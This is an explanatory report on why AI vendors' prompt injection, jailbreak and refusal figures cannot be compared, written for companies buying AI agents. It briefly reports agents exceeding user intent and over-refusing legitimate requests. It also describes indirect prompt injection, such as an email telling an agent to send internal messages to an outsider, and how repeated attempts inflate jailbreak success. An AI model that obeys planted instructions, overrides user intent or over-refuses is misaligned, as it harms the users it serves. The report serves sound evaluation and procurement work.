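# Why AI vendors' safety figures cannot be compared, and what buyers can demand

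## What do AI vendors publish about safety, and who relies on it?

Developers of large AI models publish documents describing how they tested each model for safety. Governments and researchers read these documents to judge how dangerous the models are, and businesses read them when deciding which system to buy. Each developer chooses its own tests and way of reporting the results.

Suppose a company is choosing between two vendors for an AI agent to read its customers' email and draft replies. An agent is a model that can operate software and take actions as well as write text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a figure of 0.963 for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in what an agent reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives several figures for prompt injection, one of which is 31.5%. VentureBeat (2026), a technology news outlet, put these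 two numbers side by side and warned security teams that they are not directly comparable. Both vendors have since released newer models with new documents. Neither number is much use to a buyer who does not know what kind of test produced it.

### Model cards, system cards and framework reports

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model for capability and safety. Some developers call it a model card, and even xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses that term in its opening lines.

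"Model card" is the older term. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine learning model attach a one- to two-page record. The main concern was bias. Commercial face recognition had worked badly for darker-skinned women, and people had discovered this only after the systems were in use. A card would state what the model was for and which uses were out of scope, and would break down its test results by group, such as age, sex or skin type. The paper includes two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a model that flags toxic comments.

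*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) counted organisations deciding whether to adopt a technology among its intended readers. It said that if cards became standard, "potential users can compare and contrast different models in a well-informed way". But it also noted that machine learning had no standard stress tests, whereas electronics makers publish datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions. It let developers tailor the sections, which allowed the format to spread without agreement on which tests to report. The template has a heading for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

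The system card began as a wider version of the same idea. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) wanted to document the whole system around a model: its components, how they interact and what data they use. Their employer, Meta, presented the idea to the public in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which concerned the ranking and recommendation software behind its apps. Later that year AWS (2022), Amazon's cloud business, launched "AI Service Cards" and said customers were asking for this kind of transparency. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration, but its contents are closer to what buyers see now: findings from expert testers, the developer's own evaluations, and the protections it added before release.

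The documents then grew longer. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 has more than 240 pages, and the one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed in June 2026, has 319, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Google still uses the older name, "model cards", and keeps its documents closer to the original short length. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews".

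Google's model cards can be brief partly because they summarise results that the company publishes in full in separate safety framework reports. A safety framework, such as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is a developer's standing policy on the gravest risks, including the risk that a model helps someone to make a biological weapon. A safety framework report applies that policy to a particular model. In the report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind worked through scenarios in which the model might give attackers meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assesses the overall danger from all its models together in its Risk Reports, and uses a system card to describe one new model and what it changes. OpenAI reports the tests required by its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in the system card.

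*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standardised card and adds Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" to the list of equivalents. It warns that the lack of a common structure will confuse adopters who try to compare products.

### Who reads them

Commercial buyers depend on these documents because vendors give them little else. VentureBeat calls the cards a buyer's "only first-party evidence" on prompt injection. Anthropic refers customers to the system card for safety results on its product page for Claude Opus 5.5, and Microsoft, which resells Claude models, also refers customers to Anthropic's card in its cloud catalogue. It is less clear how much the documents influence buyers' decisions. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of some 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, but downloading a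 free model is a much smaller step than signing an enterprise contract.

Governments are the other main audience. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) treated the lack of a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an apparent breach of such promises. Google later published one.

The two audiences want different things, and vendors give one of them more space. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, the chapter on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them fills about half of the forty-odd pages, while prompt injection gets part of one page. Anthropic gives prompt injection about nine pages out of more than 240.

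### The families of safety test

Refusal tests check whether a model declines requests that the developer's rules forbid. A model that declines everything would score well on these tests, so developers also measure over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests. Anthropic's test of its coding agent uses 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 permissible prompts that sound sensitive, such as requests to check a website for vulnerabilities.

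A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model give help that its rules forbid. OpenAI tests for this with multi-turn conversations in which the attacker probes the model, adapts and escalates.

Indirect prompt injection lets a third party attack the user through content that the user's agent reads. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to send recent internal messages to an outsider. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys as though the user had asked. The danger is greatest when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. A single instruction planted on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it.

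Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help with, say, making biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. A high score is a reason for concern. Developers sometimes run these tests on a version of the model with reduced safety training, because refusals would hide what it can do. Anthropic did this when it tested whether Opus 4.8 could run a political influence campaign from start to finish.

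The last family concerns the model's conduct when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI tests whether a coding agent destroys a user's work while cleaning up files. It reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Anthropic's broadest conduct test runs 2,600 sessions on each model, in which an investigator model probes the target in simulated situations and another model scores the target's behaviour.

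For the company with the email agent, prompt injection matters most, since anyone who knows the agent's address can send it text. Conduct matters almost as much, because an agent can do harm without any attacker by deleting messages or sending replies without approval. Over-refusal leaves more work for staff. Jailbreaks matter more if customers can talk to the agent directly, because customers are then its users.

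Dangerous-capability results mainly serve governments. The outside testers in OpenAI's card include two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The results can also lead to restrictions that affect ordinary buyers. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this can hinder benign users. A buyer whose staff do security work would want to know that before signing.

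### How a test produces a number

Most attack figures come from red-teaming, in which people or software deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term from military war games through cybersecurity to AI, where its meaning has become vaguer. Participants at a CSET workshop agreed that red-teaming has no established best practices. Because it can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove there are none, CSET advises treating the results as a snapshot under specific conditions rather than an assurance of safety.

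The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that succeed. A robustness score is the share of attacks the system resists. If 5 attacks in 100 succeed, the attack success rate is 5% and the robustness score is 0.95. The company reports an attack success rate of 31.5% in one document, where lower is better, and a robustness score of 0.963 in the other, where higher is better.

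The judge is the person or system that decides whether an attack has succeeded. In Anthropic's browser tests, the judge is a program, which suits attacks with a definite outcome, such as a message leaving a mailbox. Deciding whether a reply was harmful takes more interpretation, so developers use people or another AI model as the judge.

Attacks are either static, drawn from a fixed list, or adaptive, changing in response to how the target behaves. Anthropic warns that fixed lists can give "a false sense of security", because a model that handles familiar attacks well may still fail against new ones. OpenAI describes its own prompt injection test as covering known attacks. The strength of the attacker also affects the result, so a low attack success rate may reflect a strong model or a weak attacker. Shade, an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan, at first found no successful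 attacks against Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks, so the two companies trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded.

The surface is the setting in which the agent acts and can be attacked, such as a browser, a code editor or a connected email account. Safeguards are protections added around the model, such as classifiers that screen what it reads and does. An attack success rate is raw if measured without safeguards and safeguarded if measured with them. The same model can have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on the form for general use. The configuration is the exact model version together with its settings, tools, safeguards and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

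### How companies buy AI systems

A large purchase usually begins with a request for proposals, a document in which the buyer states its requirements and asks every vendor the same questions. During due diligence, the buyer checks the answers, reads the system cards, asks for missing evidence and may run its own tests. The contract then sets the vendor's obligations, and after deployment the buyer monitors the system for incidents and changes. Buyers tend to consider safety figures during due diligence. VentureBeat recommends starting earlier, by asking in the request for proposals whether the vendor used an adaptive attacker and whether anyone outside the company tried to break the system.

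Monitoring matters because models change faster than most companies buy them. Google DeepMind's index has model cards for four successive versions of its Flash model, 3.5 to 3.8, dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. A buyer who started due diligence on version 3.5 in May could have signed a contract that autumn for a model three versions behind the latest.

How a buyer gets access to a model also affects what it can check and control. With a finished product, such as a chat application or a browser assistant, the vendor sets most of the configuration and supplies the safeguards. A buyer can instead pay for access through an API, which lets its own software send requests to the vendor's model. The buyer then writes the system prompt, connects the tools and is responsible for more of the safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions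 in its app's system prompt than through the API with no system prompt. VentureBeat reports that the API also lacks the safeguards in Anthropic's browser products.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The buyer controls the whole configuration and has no vendor service filtering attacks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a template for a separate safety card, in which the developer would record what safety training the model received and whether people or other AI models supplied the feedback. Even a complete card would describe the model as released, before the buyer retrained it or connected it to a mailbox. Meta offers its prompt injection defence, LlamaFirewall, separately from its Llama models, so a company that runs Llama has to add that protection itself.

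## What does each large vendor report, and what does it leave out?

On 1 June 2026, VentureBeat published a comparison of the prompt injection tests reported by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, for corporate security teams choosing AI agents. No two companies had reported the same thing. For each one, VentureBeat listed the surfaces tested, the unit of the result, whether the company showed what happens when an attacker keeps trying, and whether outsiders took part.

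Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt injection results for four surfaces: tool use (the model calls other software), coding, computer use (the model operates a graphical desktop) and web browsing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services such as a mailbox. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on these, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Google gave no injection rate for Gemini 3. Meta had no card for a closed model, but it had tested LlamaFirewall, its separate defence software, on the public benchmark AgentDojo, where it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

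### How accurate the comparison was

The numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI match the companies' own cards. VentureBeat's account of how Anthropic arrived at its numbers is less reliable.

For the browser test, Anthropic had professional red-teamers develop attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then ran the same attacks on Opus 4.8. The company warns that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. They succeeded in 40.0% of attempts on Opus 4.7 and 31.5% on Opus 4.8. Some of that fall may be a real improvement and some may only reflect the use of attacks designed for a different model, but the card gives no way to separate the two. VentureBeat wrongly attributed the 31.5% result to an attacker that "adapted in real time".

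VentureBeat also defined the 31.5% as a share of all attempts, but Anthropic counted only the injections that the model viewed. It did so because models move through a website differently, and some never open the page with the hidden text.

Anthropic's tests of tool use only partly support the claim that it tested all four surfaces against an adaptive attacker. The main test for tool use was a fixed set of attacks from a public red-teaming arena, and Anthropic considers that test too easy for current models. Live attackers targeted tool use only during a one-week contest with prizes. The contest had four scenarios each for tool use, coding and browsing, and none for computer use.

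The card also reports many figures besides the 31.5%. When an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each coding scenario, it succeeded at least once in 57.5% of the scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning ("thinking") switched off, that figure rose to 95.0%. In the browser test with safeguards on and thinking off, no attack succeeded. A salesperson could therefore correctly quote 0% from Anthropic's card, while a competitor could correctly quote 95% for the same model.

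OpenAI discloses little more than the 0.963 that VentureBeat called "the whole disclosure". It gives two sentences of explanation and scores for four models: 0.649 for GPT-5.1, 0.971 for GPT-5.2, 0.998 for GPT-5.4 and 0.963 for GPT-5.5. It leaves out how many attacks it ran, how many attempts each attack got, whether any safeguards were on and who or what judged the outcome. It also doesn't comment on the drop from 0.998 to 0.963, although elsewhere in the card it discusses whether declines are statistically significant.

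The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, found this inadequate. He wrote in *GPT 5.5* that a score of 99.8% was "way too high to represent a realistic test" and that OpenAI had not described what it was measuring. GPT-5.1's score of 0.649 is some evidence in the test's favour, since it shows that the attacks once defeated an OpenAI model fairly often. They almost never defeated GPT-5.4, so the test could show little further improvement, though it could still show a decline. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 2 in 1,000 for GPT-5.4 to 37 in 1,000 for GPT-5.5.

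According to a March 2026 VentureBeat article, Google described Gemini 3 as its most secure model yet, with "increased resistance to prompt injections". Google reported safety improvements over its previous models but no absolute attack success rate. Buyers therefore cannot tell how often attacks succeed against Gemini 3 or its predecessors.

Meta reports absolute figures, but they measure its defence software, LlamaFirewall. The software has a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a second component that audits what the agent is doing. With both running, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time across AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

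### Setting 0.963 beside 31.5%

If we again assume that OpenAI's score is the share of attacks resisted, then 3.7% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and a buyer might conclude that Opus 4.8 is more than eight times as easy to hijack.

The two tests had little in common. OpenAI used attacks it already knew about, delivered through connectors, while Anthropic used attacks that professionals had recently developed against a closely related model, delivered through web pages. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 environments with safeguards off. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts it made, how many environments it used, or whether safeguards were on.

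The apparent winner also depends on which of Anthropic's figures the buyer picks. With safeguards on, the browser rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5%. Comparing that 0.5% with OpenAI's 3.7% is no sounder than the first comparison, but it would make GPT-5.5 look about seven times as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8.

For the company that wants an email agent, Anthropic's tool-use result is a closer match to OpenAI's test than the browser result. Both tests hide known attacks in what a tool returns to the model. In Anthropic's test, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 9.6% chance of finding an attack that worked on Opus 4.8 with thinking on. But OpenAI does not state how many attempts its attacker had, so even these two figures cannot be compared.

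### What the vendors have published since

Anthropic has kept the same four surfaces but changed most of the tests. It published its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Opus 4.8 had already recorded no successful attacks in 129 environments with safeguards on and thinking off, so the advance was smaller than the headline suggests.

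For the Claude Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic tested attacks on the model in 110 browser environments, running it inside its Claude Cowork product. Attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with the strongest safeguards on. Anthropic has also replaced the tool-use benchmark in the Opus 4.8 card with a newer one from Gray Swan, as it announced in the Opus 5 card. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and covers coding and computer use as well as tool use. It measures attack success after 1, 10 and 15 attempts, instead of the old benchmark's 1, 10 and 100.

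For coding, the same card has results from two versions of Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. Both were tested on the same 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards. The older version succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and the newer one, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87%. Anthropic regards the newer attacker as a stress test, more powerful than a real attacker is likely to be, but plans to make it the main coding test. The next card's headline coding figure could therefore be far higher than 9.26% even if the model has improved.

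Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its card again has a section on prompt injection in agents, which Mowshowitz covers under a separate heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI has changed its reporting too. VentureBeat's March article lists two injection tests, Agent JSK and PlugInject, in the GPT-5.2 card. The GPT-5.5 card gives a single connectors score, with neither name beside it. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI distinguished direct from indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that resistance to direct injection had improved.

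In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the malicious instruction. An improvement against direct injection helps a company that runs a public chatbot, but it matters much less to the company with the email agent, whose attackers are strangers sending messages. Anthropic's recent cards have no comparable figure, because Anthropic stopped reporting direct injection to concentrate on attacks by third parties. VentureBeat found that reasoning sound but noted that dropping the figure makes year-to-year comparison harder.

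The model card for Google's newest large model, Gemini 4 Argon, is dated 13 October 2026 in Google DeepMind's index. Anthropic, a competitor, gives an absolute injection rate for another recent Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in its Fable 5.1 card. That figure comes from Gray Swan, as does the card's result for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

The table shows the injection tests in five of these disclosures. The entries for Google and Meta come from VentureBeat's reading of the companies' documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since.

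| Vendor | Document and date | Surfaces tested | Unit | Attacker | Repeated attempts shown | Raw and safeguarded rates | Outside testers named for injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 system card, 28 May 2026 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Attack success rate | Fixed set for tool use; automated attacker for coding and computer use; attacks developed on Opus 4.7 for browser; live contest | Yes: up to 100 for tool use, 200 for coding and computer use, 10 for browser | Both, except for tool use | Gray Swan; contest participants |
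| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 system card, 1 September 2026 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Attack success rate, by attempt and by scenario | Fixed set across three surfaces; automated attacker for coding and computer use; attacks developed on Opus 4.7 for browser | Yes: up to 15 on the fixed set, 200 for coding and computer use, 10 for browser | Both, except on the fixed set | Gray Swan |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 system card, 23 April 2026 | Connectors | Score from 0 to 1, higher is better | Known attacks | No | Not stated | None |
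| Google | Gemini 3 Pro model card, 18 November 2025 | None with a published rate | Improvement described in words | Not stated | No | Neither | None |
| Meta | LlamaFirewall results | AgentDojo tasks | Attack success rate | Public benchmark | No | Both: 17.6% and 1.75% | None |

Anthropic's rows contain the most information and the most alarming numbers, partly because it tested harder and published more of the results. A buyer who ranked vendors by their worst published figure would put Anthropic last and Google, which published no figure, first.

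### Harmful requests and over-refusal

The differences extend beyond prompt injection. OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether their models refuse harmful requests, and cover some of the same subjects, including self-harm, but they design their tests differently in almost every respect.

OpenAI reports the share of outputs that did not break its rules in each of nine categories, including harassment, extremism, violence and non-violent crime, but gives no overall figure. Anthropic tests 16 policy areas in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and combines the results into an overall rate. OpenAI does not state which languages its test covers.

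The prompts also differ in difficulty. OpenAI built its main set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For a second test in the same card, OpenAI took a broad sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. It estimated that about 0.056% of these replies might break its harassment policy. On the main set, 17.8% of the same model's outputs in the harassment category broke the policy, a rate about 300 times higher.

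Anthropic's test set consists of requests that are harmful or clearly break its rules, which might make it easier, since obvious violations are simpler to spot than borderline ones. But Anthropic also marks the answers strictly. In one example, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic marked many such answers as failures because they contained practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. OpenAI might not have done the same.

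OpenAI and Anthropic score multi-turn conversations differently. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so a single bad reply fails the conversation.

The self-harm results show how these choices affect a comparison. Anthropic's model appears safer in the tests without an evolving conversation, where Fable 5.1, accessed through the API, scored 99.30% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.959. But OpenAI's model appears much safer in the multi-turn tests, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.937 and Fable 5.1 scored 60%. The difference between counting messages and counting conversations could account for most of the multi-turn gap. If each reply had a 93.7% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, only about 52% of ten-reply conversations would contain no bad reply.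 Real errors are probably not independent, and the two companies also wrote different scenarios, so this calculation cannot show which model is better. Fable 5.1 scored 94% in Anthropic's chat application, where the system prompt contains safety instructions.

Anthropic measures over-refusal by testing harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in the same 16 areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% in the chat application. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has no section on over-refusal, which is a serious gap for a buyer whose staff handle medical or legal questions.

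OpenAI's jailbreak results have a similar gap, because they do not show how quickly a model's resistance weakens as a conversation continues. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced an older benchmark with a multi-turn jailbreak test. It reports the result as a single aggregate for each model, a "worst-case defender success rate", where higher is better. The change addressed a real weakness. Promptfoo's own red-team test of GPT-5.2 found that jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over multiple turns, and VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card had no equivalent measure.

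### The vendors' own warnings

Both companies caution readers about comparisons, mostly with their own earlier documents. OpenAI updates its models after release and retests the latest versions for each new card, so the scores it gives for older models may "vary slightly from values published at launch". OpenAI repeats the warning in the GPT-5.6 card, which also uses a curve instead of a single score to show how performance changes with the amount of reasoning the model does. The curve is more informative, but a buyer comparing it with an older card has to know which point on it matches the older test.

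Anthropic's warning about its coding test is blunter: "Results should not be compared to previous system cards". This is because Gray Swan had trained a new attacker. VentureBeat reported in March that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.8, released less than four months later, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts. A reader who compared the two figures would think the newer model was worse, but it faced a stronger attacker.

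The browser figures can mislead in the same way. Anthropic earlier reported a raw rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5, using its own automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The later figures of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.64% for Fable 5.1 come from different sets of attacks. Anthropic refreshed the test with harder environments because its newer models had begun to defeat the old ones. The three figures are therefore weak evidence of how the models changed, though a reader comparing them in order could conclude that Anthropic's models became four times easier to hijack and then twelve times harder.

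Some published figures were wrong. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had found an error in evaluations for earlier cards. After a change in the API's default settings, tests labelled "without thinking" had run with thinking on for several models. The new card includes corrected results, but a buyer who saved the earlier figures would have no reason to doubt them without reading it.

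Anthropic also warns against comparing its multi-turn scores across risk areas, because it grades each area by different criteria. A model that scores 84% on child safety and 60% on self-harm is not necessarily worse at handling self-harm.

Despite these cautions, Anthropic used the one-week contest to describe Opus 4.8 as ahead of all comparable frontier models. The contest is better evidence than two unrelated cards, since participants attacked every model in the same scenarios without knowing which was which. Anthropic also ran its own models without their product safeguards, while competitors' models ran as their customers would get them, so any advantage should have gone to the competitors. But the contest was small, and one of the competing companies had helped to organise it.

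### Late and missing cards

Sometimes customers start using a model before the vendor has published its model card. The best-known case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose card Google published late. Google DeepMind's index shows only the latest date for each card, which for this one is now 27 June 2025, so readers cannot tell from it how long customers went without the card. The index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was "released as an experimental model only", according to a footnote.

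Vendors also revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card the day after release to add information about safeguards for API customers. It published the first GPT-5.6 card before the models were generally available and said it would update the card when they were.

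## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates can be compared if both accurately estimate the same quantity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) develops this test, mainly using jailbreaks as its example, and argues that many published comparisons fail it. All six authors work at Microsoft.

A tester counts how many attacks in a particular set succeed, but a buyer wants to know about attacks that nobody has run yet. The measured rate is therefore an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds. Three choices determine that probability. The success criteria define what counts as success. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how common each goal is. The conditions cover everything else, including what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get.

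The company with the email agent might define success as a confidential message leaving the mailbox. The attacker's goals might be mostly data theft, with some payment fraud. The conditions might be that an attacker can send any number of emails but cannot see how the agent responds. A company with a coding agent would make other choices, so its rate would measure something different.

Chouldechova and colleagues' first requirement, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Their second, measurement validity, is that each test must measure its quantity accurately. They explain the difference with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% were alive after two years and the 40% after three, the new treatment might be no better, and enrolling more patients would not settle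 the matter. They identify equivalent mistakes in widely cited studies of AI attacks.

### Attempts and scenarios

The most common mismatch is in what the tester counts. Anthropic published two rates for Claude Opus 5 from a single coding test. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. About 45 attempts succeeded, an attempt-level rate of 0.56%. Those successes occurred in 13 of the 40 scenarios, a scenario-level rate of 32.5%.

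Both figures are correct, and one is 58 times the other. If one vendor published only the first kind and a competitor published only the second, identical models could appear to differ greatly in safety.

The attempt-level rate is closer to the risk from a single attack, such as one malicious web page that an agent visits. The scenario-level rate is closer to the risk from a persistent attacker. Sending email costs almost nothing, so the company with the email agent should look at the scenario-level rate. But a rate measured over 200 attempts may overstate the risk, because Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make a real attacker easier to detect.

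Counting by attempt and counting by scenario can rank the same systems differently. In the computer-use test, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts with extended thinking on and 6.21% with it off, so thinking appeared to make the model slightly less safe. But attacks broke 7 of 14 scenarios with thinking on and 9 of 14 with it off, which reverses the order. The two measures also disagreed when Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test. The attempt-level rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. With so few scenarios, chance could explain either reversal, but a buyer who saw only one measure would not know that the two disagreed.

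### One try against 392

Researchers have also drawn doubtful conclusions by mixing units. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with an established one called GCG on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Their attack scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31, so they concluded that theirs was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined how each figure was produced. The new attack, by Huang and colleagues, varied the settings that control how a model generates text. For each harmful request, it tried 49 settings and collected eight responses under each, for a total of 392, while GCG got one response per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the request counted as a success if that response passed the judge.

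With 392 tries, even a weak attack looks strong. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 tries too.

To find out how much of the advantage came from repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 requests and 49 settings, but collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. For each setting, they then calculated the share of single responses that succeeded and the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the first rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly every setting, but the second rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

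Raising the temperature left the single-response rate roughly unchanged, because many requests became less likely to succeed while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Over 49 tries, a small chance on each try becomes a large chance of at least one success, so the 49-try rate went up.

Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks on 160 requests, giving each jailbreak about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the plain requests, without any jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a successful attack. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the result casts doubt on how much the jailbreaks added beyond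 simply repeating the request.

A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Llama 2 refused all 50 of their harmful requests when they sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times with the same wording, Llama 2 gave at least one harmful response to half of the requests, according to the stricter of their two AI judges. A rough check by hand put the figure at 42%.

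Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many tries each got. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request was allowed up to 25 responses and succeeded on 64% of requests. An attack that wraps the request in a fictional story was allowed one response and succeeded on 32%. When each was allowed at most five, the rewording attack's success rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. The change also left the rewording attack with fewer starting points, so the number of tries may not account for the whole reversal.

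All these experiments used small models, most of them several years old, so the percentages do not apply to current products. The effect of repetition still applies, because it follows from arithmetic.

### Why a formula cannot convert the units

If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

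This formula can give the wrong answer when a buyer uses it to convert one vendor's attempt-level rate into another vendor's unit. Anthropic's Opus 5 card includes results for several companies' models on attacks that Gray Swan collected through a red-teaming competition. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. With p = 0.031 and k = 15, the formula gives 38%, but the measured rate after 15 attempts was 20.0%.

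The formula gives too high a result because it assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack. If each attempt has a 3.1% chance of success in every scenario, regardless of earlier failures, then after 15 attempts attacks will have succeeded at least once in about 38% of scenarios. But if attacks always succeed in 3.1% of scenarios and never in the rest, the first attempt breaks every weak scenario, and the rate after 15 attempts is still 3.1%. A single-attempt rate of 3.1% is therefore compatible with anything from 3.1% to 38% after 15 attempts.

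Real tests fall between these extremes, since some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Extra successes in an easy scenario raise the attempt-level rate, but the scenario still counts as broken only once. The more the scenarios vary in difficulty, the further the true result falls below the formula's.

The table applies the formula to five results from the Opus 5 card. All the models had extended thinking on, and Opus 5 ran without extra safeguards.

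| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Attempt-level rate | Formula's result for all attempts | Measured result for all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attack set | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan attack set | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 8.5% |

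The formula overestimates in every test, but by different amounts, so a buyer cannot apply one standard correction. Opus 5 had almost the same attempt-level rate in coding and computer use, and the attacker had the same number of attempts in both. Yet the attacker broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successful computer-use attempts were in that one scenario.

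The formula is no more accurate in reverse. If OpenAI had published only the 20.0%, the formula would have given a single-attempt rate of about 1.5%, less than half the measured 3.1%.

The formula's result is an upper bound only if every attempt has the same chance of success. An adaptive attacker learns from failure, so its later attempts may work more often than its first. The true figure could then be higher than the formula predicts from the first attempt's success rate. The only reliable way to measure the success rate after 15 attempts is to make all 15, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of successes against the number of attempts.

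### Errors by the judge

Two tests can use the same unit and the same number of attempts and still produce misleading rates if the judge makes mistakes. A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts. If α is the true attack success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that a test will on average report:

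expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

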